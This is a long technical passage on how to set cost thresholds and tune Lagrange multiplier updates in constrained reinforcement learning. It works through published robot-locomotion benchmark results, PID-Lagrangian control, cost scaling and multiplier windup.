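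These costs are discounted with γ = 0.99, so a robot that moves at a constant speed for a long episode has a cost return of about 100 times its speed. Ant's threshold therefore allows an average speed of about 1 metre per second, and Humanoid's about 0.2. The HalfCheetah rewards confirm that the costs are discounted. The reward at each step is roughly the robot's forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, and FOCOPS received 1,612 per episode. The undiscounted sum of the robot's speeds must be at least that much, which is more than ten times the reported cost of 152.

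Halving the cost cut reward by more than half for HalfCheetah and Swimmer, while the other four robots kept at least 83% of theirs. Those four probably lost less because they also earn reward at every step for staying upright, which a speed limit doesn't take away. A designer who knows only the unconstrained cost can't predict the loss, because it depends on the whole curve V(d) and not just on where it ends.

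On HalfCheetah and Swimmer, FOCOPS also earned less reward than a simple baseline would. A robot that stands still has about zero reward and zero cost. Choosing by coin toss before each run whether to stand still or use the unconstrained policy would therefore give about half the unconstrained cost and half the reward on average, whereas FOCOPS kept only 42% and 37% of the reward. The constraint on expected cost permits this mixture, although using the unconstrained policy in half the runs would not normally count as obeying a speed limit.

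Zhang and colleagues also tested thresholds at 25%, 50% and 75% of the unconstrained cost. For Ant, these are about 52, 103 and 155, based on the figures in the table. They report that FOCOPS learned policies that satisfied the constraint at each level. Testing several thresholds is useful because an algorithm that works at one might fail at a stricter one.

### What the preliminary run leaves unknown

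A preliminary run on reward alone does not reveal the lowest achievable cost, so a threshold set at a fraction of the unconstrained cost may be infeasible. This is less of a risk in the speed tasks because a robot can move very slowly at almost no cost. In the slow, fast and sprint example, where costs range from 10 to 90, half of the unconstrained cost is 45, which is feasible, but a tenth is 9, which is below the minimum. If the agent could not go slow, the range would be 50 to 90 and even half would be infeasible.

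A second preliminary run, with cost minimisation as its only objective, would fix this. If L is the lowest cost it finds and U is the unconstrained cost, the designer can set

$$d = L + \alpha\,(U-L)$$

for some α between 0 and 1. With α = 1/2, this gives 50 when the agent can go slow and 70 when it can't, and both are feasible.

An untrained policy cannot replace that second run. The theory behind FOCOPS assumes that the initial policy is feasible, but on Swimmer the untrained policy already exceeded the cost threshold of 24.52. Training reduced the cost to about 25.

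The upper end is uncertain too, because PPO may not find the policy with the highest reward. On Hopper, the constrained agent earned slightly more reward than the unconstrained agent, at half the cost. Removing a constraint can never lower the best achievable reward, so the unconstrained agent had not found the best policy, and that policy's cost could be higher or lower than the one measured.

*Safety-Gymnasium*, a benchmark by Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), contains a more extreme case. In one of its tasks, a simple robot called Point pushes a box to a series of goals while avoiding obstacles. Unconstrained PPO earned a return of 0.82 at a cost of 57.80, whereas a constrained algorithm earned 4.35 at a cost of 23.47. A threshold at half of PPO's cost would be about 29, and the designer could not learn from the PPO run that a policy with a much higher return existed below that threshold.

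When a threshold is set at half the cost of an unconstrained algorithm, the choice of algorithm can change it by a large factor. Ji and colleagues also tested a humanoid whose joints are divided between cooperating agents, with a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. Two unconstrained algorithms, MAPPO and HAPPO, had costs of 158.61 and 429.61. Halving these costs gives thresholds of about 79 and 215 for the same robot and task.

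Better training has a similar effect. On HalfCheetah, the PPO agent of Ji and colleagues earned 7,014, while Zhang and colleagues' results imply that theirs earned about 3,800. Since most of the reward is forward speed, calibrating with the stronger agent would have produced a threshold nearly twice as high. Results may even differ between runs within one study. In the main experiment, FOCOPS's final costs on Ant and HalfCheetah were within 1% of the thresholds, but in the later test its costs were 55% and 47% of PPO's. If FOCOPS's costs were the same both times, PPO's cost must have been about 187 on Ant and 324 on HalfCheetah, which differ by 9% and 7% from the values the thresholds imply.

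Cost returns also depend on how long the agent survives, because an episode stops accumulating cost when the simulated humanoid falls. Zhang and colleagues report that a version of PPO with a cost penalty earned a reward of only 471 on Humanoid, at a cost of 18.89, while FOCOPS earned 4,530 at almost the same cost. The humanoid gets about 5 points for each step it stays upright, so the PPO agent probably fell after around a hundred steps. If an unconstrained agent fell this early, its cost would also be low, and a threshold set at half that cost would be strict for any agent that had learned to walk.

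### One cost limit for a whole benchmark

Using a single threshold for a benchmark's dozens of tasks saves a great deal of calibration. Ji and colleagues used a limit of 25 on the undiscounted cost of an episode for every algorithm and every task. They used the same limit when comparing their implementations with OpenAI's released code for Safety Gym, the earlier benchmark that theirs extends. Zhang and colleagues likewise used one threshold, 50, for both robots in a second set of experiments, where Ant and Humanoid move around a circle without leaving a safe strip. They ran unconstrained PPO only for comparison.

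A cost limit of 25 is much stricter on some tasks than on others. In the single-agent tasks of Ji and colleagues, unconstrained PPO had costs from 32.70 to 959.76 per episode. The table shows five of these tasks, and its last column gives the highest reward, relative to PPO, of any constrained algorithm that stayed within the limit.

| Task | Unconstrained cost | 25 as a share of it | Best reward within the limit |
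|---|---|---|---|
| Doggo (a four-legged robot), pushing a box | 32.70 | 76% | 53% |
| Point, reaching goals | 48.20 | 52% | 72% |
| Racecar, pressing buttons | 343.15 | 7% | none within the limit |
| Car, pressing buttons | 398.81 | 6% | 1% |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 959.76 | 3% | 73% |

PPO, which is unconstrained, exceeded the cost limit on every task. However, the ratio of the limit to PPO's cost is a poor predictor of difficulty. The humanoid had to cut its cost by 97% and kept almost three quarters of its reward, while the car had to cut its cost by slightly less and kept almost none of its reward.

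The cost functions explain much of this difference. In the speed tasks, Ji and colleagues set the cost to 1 for each step on which the speed exceeds a limit $v_{\text{limit}}$ and to 0 otherwise. A robot that slows down to just below $v_{\text{limit}}$ avoids the cost entirely and still covers a lot of ground. The car can't avoid the cost this way, because it has to drive past hazards and moving objects to reach the buttons and get any reward.

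A speed task therefore has two limits. The cost function contains the speed limit $v_{\text{limit}}$, and the threshold allows 25 steps per episode to exceed it, or 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode. The designer also needs some knowledge of the robot to choose $v_{\text{limit}}$. If it is above the robot's top speed, no step incurs a cost and the threshold has no effect. If it is far below any useful speed, the robot can't both perform the task and satisfy the constraint. Thresholds from the two studies can't be compared even for the same robot, because 151.99 for HalfCheetah is a discounted sum of speeds and 25 is a number of steps.

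On the racecar's button task, all eight constrained algorithms exceeded the cost limit of 25, with costs from 29.83 to 130.63, and their rewards were close to zero. It is more likely that the algorithms failed to learn than that the limit is infeasible, since two of them stayed within 25 on a harder level of the task with more obstacles. The results from the easier level alone would not distinguish between these explanations.

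### A test of a uniform threshold

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) chose thresholds for six Safety-Gymnasium tasks to evaluate the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, which learns costs from human comparisons. They used 5 for three speed-limited robots, 20 for reaching goals, 35 for pushing a box and 40 for pressing buttons. They argue that thresholds should rise with task difficulty, because a uniform threshold is too loose to test anything on easy tasks and makes hard ones infeasible. To check this, they repeated the experiments with a threshold of 20 for every task.

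The table shows the returns of PPO-Lag, a version of PPO that adjusts a penalty on cost during training. PPO-Lag received the true costs, so errors in learning the cost function can't explain its results.

| Task | Task-specific threshold | Return at that threshold | Return at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
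| Goal | 20 | 23.50 | 23.50 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

Li and colleagues overstate the result on Push and Button when they describe it as a collapse to near zero for all methods. PPO-Lag kept 38% of its return on Push and 29% on Button. The return of their own method fell from 3.20 to 1.77 on Push and from 8.73 to 1.78 on Button. Only RLSF, an earlier method for learning costs from human feedback, had a negative return on Button, and its return there was already negative at the threshold of 40.

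The threshold of 20 was feasible on Push and Button, where PPO-Lag's costs were 19.82 and 18.50. On the speed tasks, its costs were between 19.54 and 20.78, close to the threshold. The threshold was binding on all six tasks, but meeting it reduced reward by very different amounts.

The Lagrange multiplier λ, which is the slope of V(d), measures how much return is lost per unit reduction in cost, and results at two thresholds are enough for a rough estimate. On Button, lowering the cost from 38.25 to 18.50 reduced the return by 6.34, or 0.32 per unit of cost, which is 3.6% of the return at the looser threshold. On HalfCheetah, the same calculation gives about 0.4% per unit. On Walker2d, the two returns differ by 18 points, much less than the variation between runs, so the slope is indistinguishable from zero.

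Li and colleagues also say that the uniform threshold made the methods indistinguishable on the two hard tasks, Push and Button. Three of the four methods did have similar returns on Push, between 1.77 and 1.90. But a baseline with a simpler model of human preferences had a cost of 28.21 on Push and 25.72 on Button, well above the threshold of 20, so a comparison that included violations could still distinguish it from the others.

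Task-specific thresholds are well suited to comparing algorithms. An experiment is most informative where algorithms can both satisfy the constraint and make progress on the task, and the uniform test shows that a single threshold doesn't achieve this. However, choosing 35 for Push and 40 for Button requires knowing roughly what returns are available at different costs, which is more knowledge than calibration from one unconstrained run requires. As a safety rule, this protocol would be perverse, since it would allow a robot twice as much unsafe contact while pressing buttons as while reaching goals, merely because pressing buttons safely is harder.

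### Thresholds in multi-objective reinforcement learning

The same problem arises in *thresholded lexicographic ordering*, a method from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent has several objectives that may conflict. The designer ranks the objectives and sets a threshold for each one except the last. The agent compares actions on the first objective, treating all values beyond its threshold as equally good, and uses the next objective to break ties.

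With cost as the first objective and reward as the second, let $Q_c(a)$ and $Q_r(a)$ be the expected cost and reward returns after action a. The agent picks an action with the lowest value of

$$\max\big(Q_c(a),\, d\big)$$

and, among those that tie, the one with the highest $Q_r(a)$. Suppose the agent from the running example has to pick one speed and keep to it, so its possible costs are 10, 50 and 90. With d = 60, slow and fast both count as 60 and sprint counts as 90, so the agent goes fast. With d = 95, all three tie and the agent sprints. With d = 5, no two speeds tie, so the agent goes slow and reward plays no part in the decision.

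A threshold that is too high therefore makes the first objective irrelevant, and one that is too low makes all the later ones irrelevant. An infeasible threshold still produces a policy here, the one with the lowest cost, whereas it leaves the constrained problem with no solution. The mistake is also easier to miss, because the agent appears to work normally but accomplishes little.

One remedy is to train first with a weighted sum of the objectives and take the thresholds from the results. In the example, an agent that maximises reward minus 2 times cost scores 80 for slow, 100 for fast and 60 for sprint, so it goes fast and has a cost return of 50. The designer learns that a threshold of 50 is feasible and allows a reward of 200. A weight of 0 is the same as an unconstrained run and gives a cost of 90, while a weight of 3 makes the agent go slow, with a cost of 10. From these three runs,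 the designer learns both ends of the range and a point between them, which is more than Zhang and colleagues learned from one. But the designer doesn't know in advance which weights will produce different policies, and may have to try many.

The other remedy is to adjust the threshold according to past performance. A designer could start at d = 90, lower the threshold whenever the agent meets it reliably, and raise it if the agent keeps failing. This needs no separate run and keeps the threshold near what the agent can currently do. But the threshold then depends on the agent's ability. If a poor algorithm never gets its cost below 70, the threshold settles around 70, even if a policy with a cost of 10 exists. This may be acceptable for a second objective such as speed or comfort, but for injuries people generally want the threshold to stay fixed while the agent improves.

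### Limits from outside the training process

Calibration from an unconstrained run has a similar defect. Suppose the workshop robot spends 60 seconds near people when it ignores cost, and its threshold is set at half that, 30 seconds. If the firm moves the delivery point and the fastest route now takes 100 seconds near people, the threshold rises to 50 seconds, although people's tolerance for the robot has not changed. Halving the cost may also leave a reckless agent reckless, and it gains little if the agent was already harmless.

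The preliminary run may also cause the harm that the constraint is meant to prevent. For the workshop robot, a million one-second steps would be 1,000 runs. At 60 seconds near people per run, the robot would spend almost 17 hours near them before constrained training began.

The usual reply is that researchers do this in simulation. Ji and colleagues note that training at present typically happens mostly or entirely in simulation, where safety concerns are minimal. This is a fair defence of Zhang and colleagues, whose robots existed only in the physics simulator MuJoCo. It is weaker if training moves to the real world, as Ji and colleagues expect, because some situations, such as people and machines sharing control, are hard to simulate. A designer can still calibrate in a simulator first, but the cost range there may differ from the real one, especially if simulated people don't move out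 of the robot's way or into its path as real people do.

A second reply is that many real limits come from outside the training run. A law may set a maximum speed, and a manufacturer may specify the highest temperature a motor can withstand. Designers can state such a limit without knowing the achievable cost range. The limit has a justification that "50% of PPO" lacks, and it stays the same when someone finds a better algorithm.

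Ji and colleagues include tasks with physical limits of this kind. Two robotic hands throw and catch a ball, and a step costs 1 if certain joints of a forefinger leave the middle half of their full range. One joint can move from −20° to 20° but must stay between −10° and 10°, and two others can move from 0° to 90° but must stay between 22.5° and 67.5°. The full range comes from the design of the hand, so nobody has to train an agent to find it. But the designer still has to choose a threshold for how many steps may violate the limits, and Ji and colleagues again use 25.

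The cost and threshold that represent an external limit must also preserve its meaning. A legal speed limit applies at every moment, but Zhang and colleagues limit a discounted total, which gives little weight to speeding late in a run. Ji and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to each step above the limit, which is closer to the law, but a threshold of 25 then permits 25 violations per episode.

Even a perfectly translated limit may be impossible to meet. If a regulation implied d = 5 in the running example, no policy could comply. Raising d would defeat the purpose of the regulation, so the designer would have to change the task or the robot, perhaps by adding a speed below slow. The designer can partly test whether a limit is feasible by training an agent to minimise cost alone. If the agent's cost is within the limit, the limit is feasible in the environment where the designer ran the test.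 If the cost is above the limit, the limit may be infeasible, or the agent may not have found a policy that meets it.

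## Lagrangian methods in deep reinforcement learning

Lagrangian methods enforce a threshold d by adjusting the multiplier λ, the weight on cost, during training. The multiplier rises while the agent's measured cost is above d and falls while it is below. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ a learned price of constraint violation. The designer doesn't have to guess λ but must choose how fast it changes, and a good choice depends on how large the costs are.

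### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian adds this rule to PPO. The following example uses the settings from *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), with a threshold of 25.

1. The agent runs its current policy for 20,000 steps, which is 20 episodes of 1,000 steps each.
2. The program adds up the costs of each episode and averages the totals to estimate $J_c$. Suppose the average is 45.
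3. It updates the multiplier with step size α = 0.035:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\big).$$

If λ was 1, it becomes 1 + 0.035 × 20 = 1.7.

4. Two neural networks, called critics, predict future reward and future cost from each state. The program uses them to estimate two *advantages* for every action the agent took. $A_r$ is the extra reward the action brings compared with the policy's average from that state, and $A_c$ is the extra cost. It combines them into

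$$A = \frac{A_r - \lambda A_c}{1+\lambda}.$$

5. PPO makes actions with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. It removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one iteration.

Suppose that driving close past an obstacle has $A_r = 2$ and $A_c = 1.5$. With λ = 1, the combined advantage is 0.25, so the agent would drive this way more often. Raising λ to 1.7 lowers the combined advantage to about −0.2, so the agent would do it less often.

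The threshold d appears only in step 3. For a given λ, the policy update is the same whether d is 25 or 2,500, so d affects behaviour only through the accumulated differences between $J_c$ and d.

OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, compares the threshold d with the mean undiscounted cost of an episode. However, the cost critic in the settings above discounts with γ = 0.99, so the policy update reduces discounted cost while the multiplier responds to undiscounted cost.

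Dividing by 1 + λ limits the size of the policy update. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) introduced this rescaling in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* because a large λ can otherwise change the network's parameters so much in one step that learning becomes unstable. The rescaling doesn't change which policy is best for a given λ.

TRPO-Lagrangian uses the same multiplier rule but builds on Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which explicitly limits the distance between the old policy and the new one. OmniSafe also applies the rule to several other algorithms. Its *Lagrangian Methods* warns that results are sensitive to the initial value and step size of λ. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too small, it may violate the constraint.

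The size of each step in λ also depends on the optimiser, which OmniSafe lets the user choose. The step equals α($J_c$ − d) only with plain gradient ascent. Adam, a popular alternative, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so its first step is α whether the agent exceeds the threshold by 5 or by 50. Adam also includes momentum, which carries past gradients into later steps. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) finds that momentum fails in Lagrangian optimisation, which is unsurprising because λ is already a sum of past violations and momentum makes it even slower to reverse.

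### One critic or two

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor introduced *reward constrained policy optimisation* (RCPO) in 2018. It replaces the reward with r − λc, trains an ordinary actor-critic algorithm on the result, and updates λ by gradient ascent. Existing algorithms need little modification because they still optimise a single reward.

Stooke and colleagues point out that RCPO has one critic for reward minus λ times cost, which is a problem if λ changes quickly. Suppose a state leads to an expected reward of 10 and an expected cost of 8. Its combined value is 2 when λ = 1 and −3.6 when λ = 1.7, so the critic's prediction is out of date as soon as λ changes. With separate critics for reward and cost, the predictions of 10 and 8 remain correct, and only the weight changes.

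The convergence proofs for RCPO and similar methods require λ to change more slowly than the policy. The policy then has time to adapt to each value of λ, but it may violate the constraint for many iterations before the penalty is large enough to stop the violations.

### Oscillation and PID control

Even with a well-chosen step size, the cost can swing above and below the threshold. Suppose d is 25, λ starts at 0, and the cost in three successive iterations is 65, 45 and 25. With α = 0.035, λ becomes 1.4, then 2.1, and stays at 2.1. The penalty is therefore at its highest when the cost reaches the threshold, and it keeps pushing the cost down. λ begins to fall only when the cost is below 25, and by the time it is low enough for the cost to stop falling, the agent may be far below the threshold. The cost then rises back above the threshold.

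The mathematics resembles that of a weight on a spring. Let x be the policy's parameters, f(x) the negative of the reward and g(x) the amount by which cost exceeds the threshold. In continuous time, and ignoring the limit λ ≥ 0, the method follows

$$\dot{x} = -\nabla f - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \dot{\lambda} = \alpha g.$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha\, g\,\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g.$$

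The last term on the left acts like the spring, pulling the parameters back towards the threshold, and A acts like friction. With too little friction, the system oscillates. Platt and Barr derived this in 1988 for neural networks with constraints.

Stooke and colleagues observed that a multiplier that adds up violations is what control engineers call an integral controller. They added the two other standard components to obtain proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

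$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Δ is the current violation $J_c - d$, and I is the running sum of violations, which cannot fall below zero. The term ∂ is the increase in cost since the previous iteration, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three coefficients. If $K_P$ and $K_D$ are zero, the update is the ordinary method with step size $K_I$.

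With $K_I$ = 0.035 and $K_P$ = 0.05, the costs of 65, 45 and 25 now produce multipliers of 3.4, 3.1 and 2.1. The penalty is stronger at first and starts to fall before the cost reaches the threshold. In the spring equation, the proportional term adds $\beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}$ to the friction, which is never negative, where β is the strength of the proportional control. The derivative term raises λ when the cost is climbing, even below the threshold.

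Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym. In one experiment, Doggo, a four-legged robot, had to press buttons under a cost threshold of 50, 100, 150 or 200 per episode, without discounting. With $K_I$ = 0.01 alone, its costs and returns oscillated. Adding $K_P$ = 1 damped the oscillations at all four thresholds.

They also varied $K_I$ on a task where Doggo walks to a series of goals, with a threshold of 50 and four runs per setting. Integral control stopped oscillating when $K_I$ was large enough, but the robot then earned less reward. On the button task, λ swung between extremes at $K_I$ = 0.1, so the robot learned almost nothing about reward in many iterations. With proportional control, oscillations mostly disappeared on the goal task for $K_I$ above 0.0001 and returns stayed fairly high up to about 0.1, which gave the designer a roughly thousandfold range to choose from.

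*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, reports no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a simulated car had to reach goals, both earned an average reward of 2.91. The mean safety cost was 13.72 with PID-Lagrangian and 16.65 with TRPO-Lagrangian, but 1% of episodes exceeded a cost of 83 with PID-Lagrangian, compared with about 64 with TRPO-Lagrangian.

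The tolerance for different settings may also depend on having only one constraint. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID control with several constraints and found fairly stable behaviour only in a narrow range of settings, such as $K_I$ = 0.001. This is plausibly because each multiplier changes the policy, which alters the costs that the other multipliers respond to.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a newer controller that treats all unknown influences on the agent's cost as a disturbance, estimates it and compensates for it. The ordinary and PID rules are special cases of this method in form. The method reduced oscillation in simulation, but its performance on real robots is unknown.

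### Off-policy versions

PPO and TRPO learn only from data that the current policy has collected. An off-policy algorithm stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly, so it needs fewer interactions with the environment. This is an advantage for safety, because every interaction can cause harm while the policy is imperfect.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an off-policy algorithm that maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied. In the Lagrangian version, SAC-Lag, critics $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ predict the reward and cost returns of an action. Leaving out SAC's bonus, the policy minimises

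$$-Q_r(s,a) + \lambda\, Q_c(s,a)$$

over states drawn from memory. *SGPC* (2026) gives this loss for SAC-Lag and for TD3-Lag, which builds on TD3, a similar algorithm with a deterministic policy.

$J_c$ is difficult to estimate. If the program uses the cost critic for this, errors in the critic cause errors in λ. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* that off-policy learning makes this worse, because much of the stored data comes from older policies that behaved differently. If the critic underestimates cost early in training, λ stays too low and the agent keeps choosing actions with high reward and high cost.

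Their remedy is an *augmented Lagrangian*, which replaces the term $\lambda(Q_c - d)$ with

$$\frac{\max\big(0,\ \lambda + \rho\,(Q_c - d)\big)^2 - \lambda^2}{2\rho}, \qquad \rho > 0.$$

Differentiating this with respect to $Q_c$ shows that the weight on cost is now $\max(0, \lambda + \rho(Q_c - d))$. With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, an action whose predicted cost is 10 above the threshold gets a weight of 2, and one 10 below gets a weight of 0. The penalty responds immediately to a predicted violation, much as it does with proportional control. Because d also enters the policy update, a threshold on the wrong scale distorts the comparison of individual actions as well as the growth of λ.

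*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) updates λ using the recorded total costs of recent episodes instead of the critic. It compares the threshold d with the mean of the worst fraction of these costs, so errors in the critic don't affect the comparison. This also changes the meaning of d. The workshop robot that causes 60 seconds of nearness on a quarter of its runs and 20 on the rest has a mean of 30, but the mean of its worst quarter is 60. A threshold of 30 is therefore much stricter under this method than under the standard one.

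Keswani and colleagues also compared four simpler off-policy methods under a threshold of 25. On Ant with a speed limit, adding PID control to SAC lowered the mean cost from 13.68 to 4.58 and slightly raised the return, from 1,707 to 1,823. Adding it to TD3 raised the cost from 23.86 to 40.47, well over the threshold, and the return from 1,613 to 2,948. On HalfCheetah, PID control raised the cost with both algorithms, from 7.17 to 12.41 with SAC and from 13.78 to 44.62 with TD3. Controller settings that work with one learning algorithm may therefore fail with another, even with the same robot and threshold.

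### The scale of the costs

Changing the units of cost changes how a Lagrangian method behaves, even if the designer converts the threshold correctly. In the slow, fast and sprint example, the optimal multiplier λ is 2.5 at d = 45. If the designer multiplies all costs by 10 and sets d to 450, the constraint allows the same policies and the best one still earns 187.5. But one unit of cost is now worth a tenth as much reward, so the optimal λ falls to 0.25.

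The multiplier moves in the opposite way. Let α be 0.01 and let the agent exceed the original threshold by 20.

| | Original costs | Costs and threshold × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal λ | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Violation | 20 | 200 |
| Change in λ in one update | 0.2 | 2 |
| Change in penalty for the same behaviour | 0.2 | 20 |

The last row is the change in λc for behaviour that originally cost 1 and now costs 10. It is 100 times as large, because λ changes ten times as much and multiplies a cost ten times as high. Starting from zero, one update takes λ 8% of the way to its optimum in the original units, but to eight times the optimum after the conversion. The designer would have to divide α by 100 to restore the original behaviour. With Adam, the difference would be only tenfold, because its steps don't depend on the scale of the gradient.

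Stooke and colleagues studied the corresponding problem for rewards. Multiplying rewards by a factor multiplies the optimal λ by the same factor, so the coefficients of the controller must change too. They trained a simple robot to reach goals under a threshold of 25, with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, and the three runs learned in very different ways. They then multiplied the cost gradient by the ratio

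$$\beta = \frac{\lVert \nabla J_r \rVert}{\lVert \nabla J_c \rVert},$$

which makes reward and cost contribute equally to the policy update at λ = 1. With this correction, learning was nearly identical across all three reward scales.

The correction makes the effect of a given λ independent of the units of cost, but the update still adds α($J_c$ − d) to λ, and this term becomes ten times as large if costs are expressed in units a tenth the size. Dividing the violation by a typical cost would remove this remaining factor of ten, but the designer would have to know what a typical cost is.

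*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a scale of this kind for agents that adapt to new tasks after training, without changes to their networks. It scales its multiplier updates by the highest threshold of interest, 15 or 50 depending on the environment. To set the maximum multiplier, the designer tries eight fixed values between 0.3 and 1,000 and picks the largest up to which the return stays above 75% of its level without a penalty. This maximum was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in two others, so a value that suits one environment could be thirty times too high or too low for another.

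Cost scales also differ between tasks that use the same units. In the benchmark of Ji and colleagues, unconstrained agents had episode costs from about 33 to 960, and the threshold d was always 25. At those costs, the violation would range from about 8 to 935. With α = 0.035, λ would rise by 0.27 per update on the task with the lowest cost and by almost 33 on the task with the highest. Choosing α sensibly therefore requires some of the same knowledge of the cost range as choosing d.

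### Sensitivity to the multiplier and the threshold

Spoor and colleagues measured how much these choices matter on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, with ten runs per value, to find the return achievable at each level of cost. They also trained agents with λ updated by gradient ascent or PID control, under two thresholds per task. The study took 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

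The best λ for a given threshold differed between tasks, and results at the same λ varied a lot between runs. Choosing a fixed λ from the measured curves didn't reliably produce the intended cost. On a task where a robot circles inside a safe area, the λ selected for a threshold of 25 gave a cost of 4.75. On Ant, the selected λ gave an average return of −2,602, while agents with an adjustable λ had returns above 3,300. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of the misses to their smoothing of the curves, but a designer with far fewer runs would have even less accurate curves.

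Neither update rule was better throughout. The table shows six of their sixteen comparisons.

| Task | Threshold | Return, gradient | Cost, gradient | Return, PID | Cost, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 10 | 6.62 | 9.06 | 22.34 | 27.47 |
| Goal | 25 | 22.83 | 25.52 | 24.73 | 30.84 |
| Button | 10 | 0.47 | 7.78 | 3.83 | 15.56 |
| Button | 25 | 5.59 | 26.73 | 5.41 | 24.85 |
| Push | 25 | 4.38 | 25.35 | 5.49 | 20.36 |
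| Ant, speed limit | 25 | 3,387 | 27.75 | 3,332 | 18.60 |

On Button, the gradient method met only the stricter threshold, while PID met only the looser one. If the benchmark had used just one of these thresholds, the choice would have determined which method looked clearly better.

These results are weak evidence against PID control in general, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, $K_P$ = $K_I$ = 0.0001 and $K_D$ = 0. On Goal with a threshold of 10, the PID agent's final violation was 17.47, which adds less than 0.002 to λ through the proportional term, so there was almost no damping. The integral term adds the same small amount at each update. At that rate, it would take all 1,750 updates of a run to raise λ by 3, whereas the gradient rule as written would take five with its step size of 0.035. The PID agent may have exceeded the threshold simply because its multiplier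 changed slowly. Stooke and colleagues used proportional coefficients of 0.25 and 1, which are thousands of times larger.

The effect of tightening the threshold also varied by task. On Goal, lowering the threshold from 25 to 10 reduced the gradient method's cost from 25.52 to 9.06 and its return by 71%, a loss of about one unit of return for each unit of cost removed. On the circling task, reducing the cost from 19.94 to 9.61 made no clear difference to the return. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing each task at several thresholds chosen from its own curve, such as 15 and 40 for Goal or 50 and 150 for Button. This is sound advice for a benchmark, but finding each curve took 250 runs.

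The curves show what PPO achieved, which may be less than what is possible. For Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, return rose steeply up to a cost of about 25, slowly from there to 300, and then steeply again. Since V(d) is concave, the true curve can't get steeper as cost rises. Either the agents on the flat part had not learned the best policies at their costs, or the smoothing distorted the curve. Preliminary results with SAC gave curves of different shapes, which also suggests that the curves depend on the learning algorithm.

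The average cost can also be below the threshold despite many violations. With a threshold of 25, the gradient method's mean cost on HalfCheetah was 22.26, but the standard deviation across runs was 15.09, so some runs probably ended well above 25. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter threshold than they need, which would make violations less likely but lower the reward somewhat.

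### What a bad threshold does to the multiplier

If a threshold is slack, λ falls to zero once the cost stays below d. OmniSafe logs λ during training, so this is easy to detect.

An infeasible threshold has the opposite effect. Suppose the lowest attainable cost exceeds d by 5. Every update then adds at least 5α to λ, however well the agent behaves, which is 0.175 when α = 0.035. One of Spoor and colleagues' runs had 1,750 updates. After that many, a multiplier that started at 1 would be at least 307, and reward would have a weight of 1/(1 + λ), or about 0.3%, in the policy update. With Adam, λ would grow by roughly α per update instead of 5α, but still without end.

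Setting the threshold d too low can continue to harm training after the designer corrects it. If the designer raises d until the agent's cost is 5 below it, λ falls by only 0.175 per update and takes another 1,750 updates to return to 1. Until λ is much lower, the agent largely ignores its task. Control engineers call this accumulation "windup", and it also affects the integral term of PID control.

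*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) addresses the rapid growth of the integral when the threshold is tight and the initial policy is unsafe. Instead of adding each violation δ to the integral I, the method moves I part of the way towards it:

$$I \leftarrow I + w\,(\delta - I).$$

If w is between 0 and 1 and the violation remains at 5, I levels off at 5. However, I also decays to zero when the violation does. A binding threshold requires a positive λ even when the agent meets it exactly, but this rule can sustain a positive λ only if the agent keeps exceeding the threshold slightly. Stooke and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary integral, which eliminates lasting violations.

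Another option is to cap λ. OmniSafe allows this but sets no cap by default, and Spoor and colleagues capped their PID multipliers at 100. If the cap is below the optimal λ, the agent gains more reward by breaking the constraint than it loses in penalties, so the threshold can't be enforced even if it is feasible. The Slater gap gives a safe cap, but a designer who knew the gap would already know that the threshold was feasible.

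In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) trained a SAC agent to reach a goal in a simulated arena under an impossible constraint, that it never touch the ground. After 7.5 million steps, they replaced this with a feasible constraint for the last 2.5 million. With ordinary multipliers, λ and the policy updates kept growing, the critic's errors diverged and the agent's performance collapsed. The test was meant to simulate a feasible constraint that the agent takes a long time to learn to satisfy, which can cause the same problem.

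Their solution is to make the weights on reward and cost add up to 1. With K constraints, they compute each multiplier from an adjustable number $z_k$ with the softmax function:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k,$$

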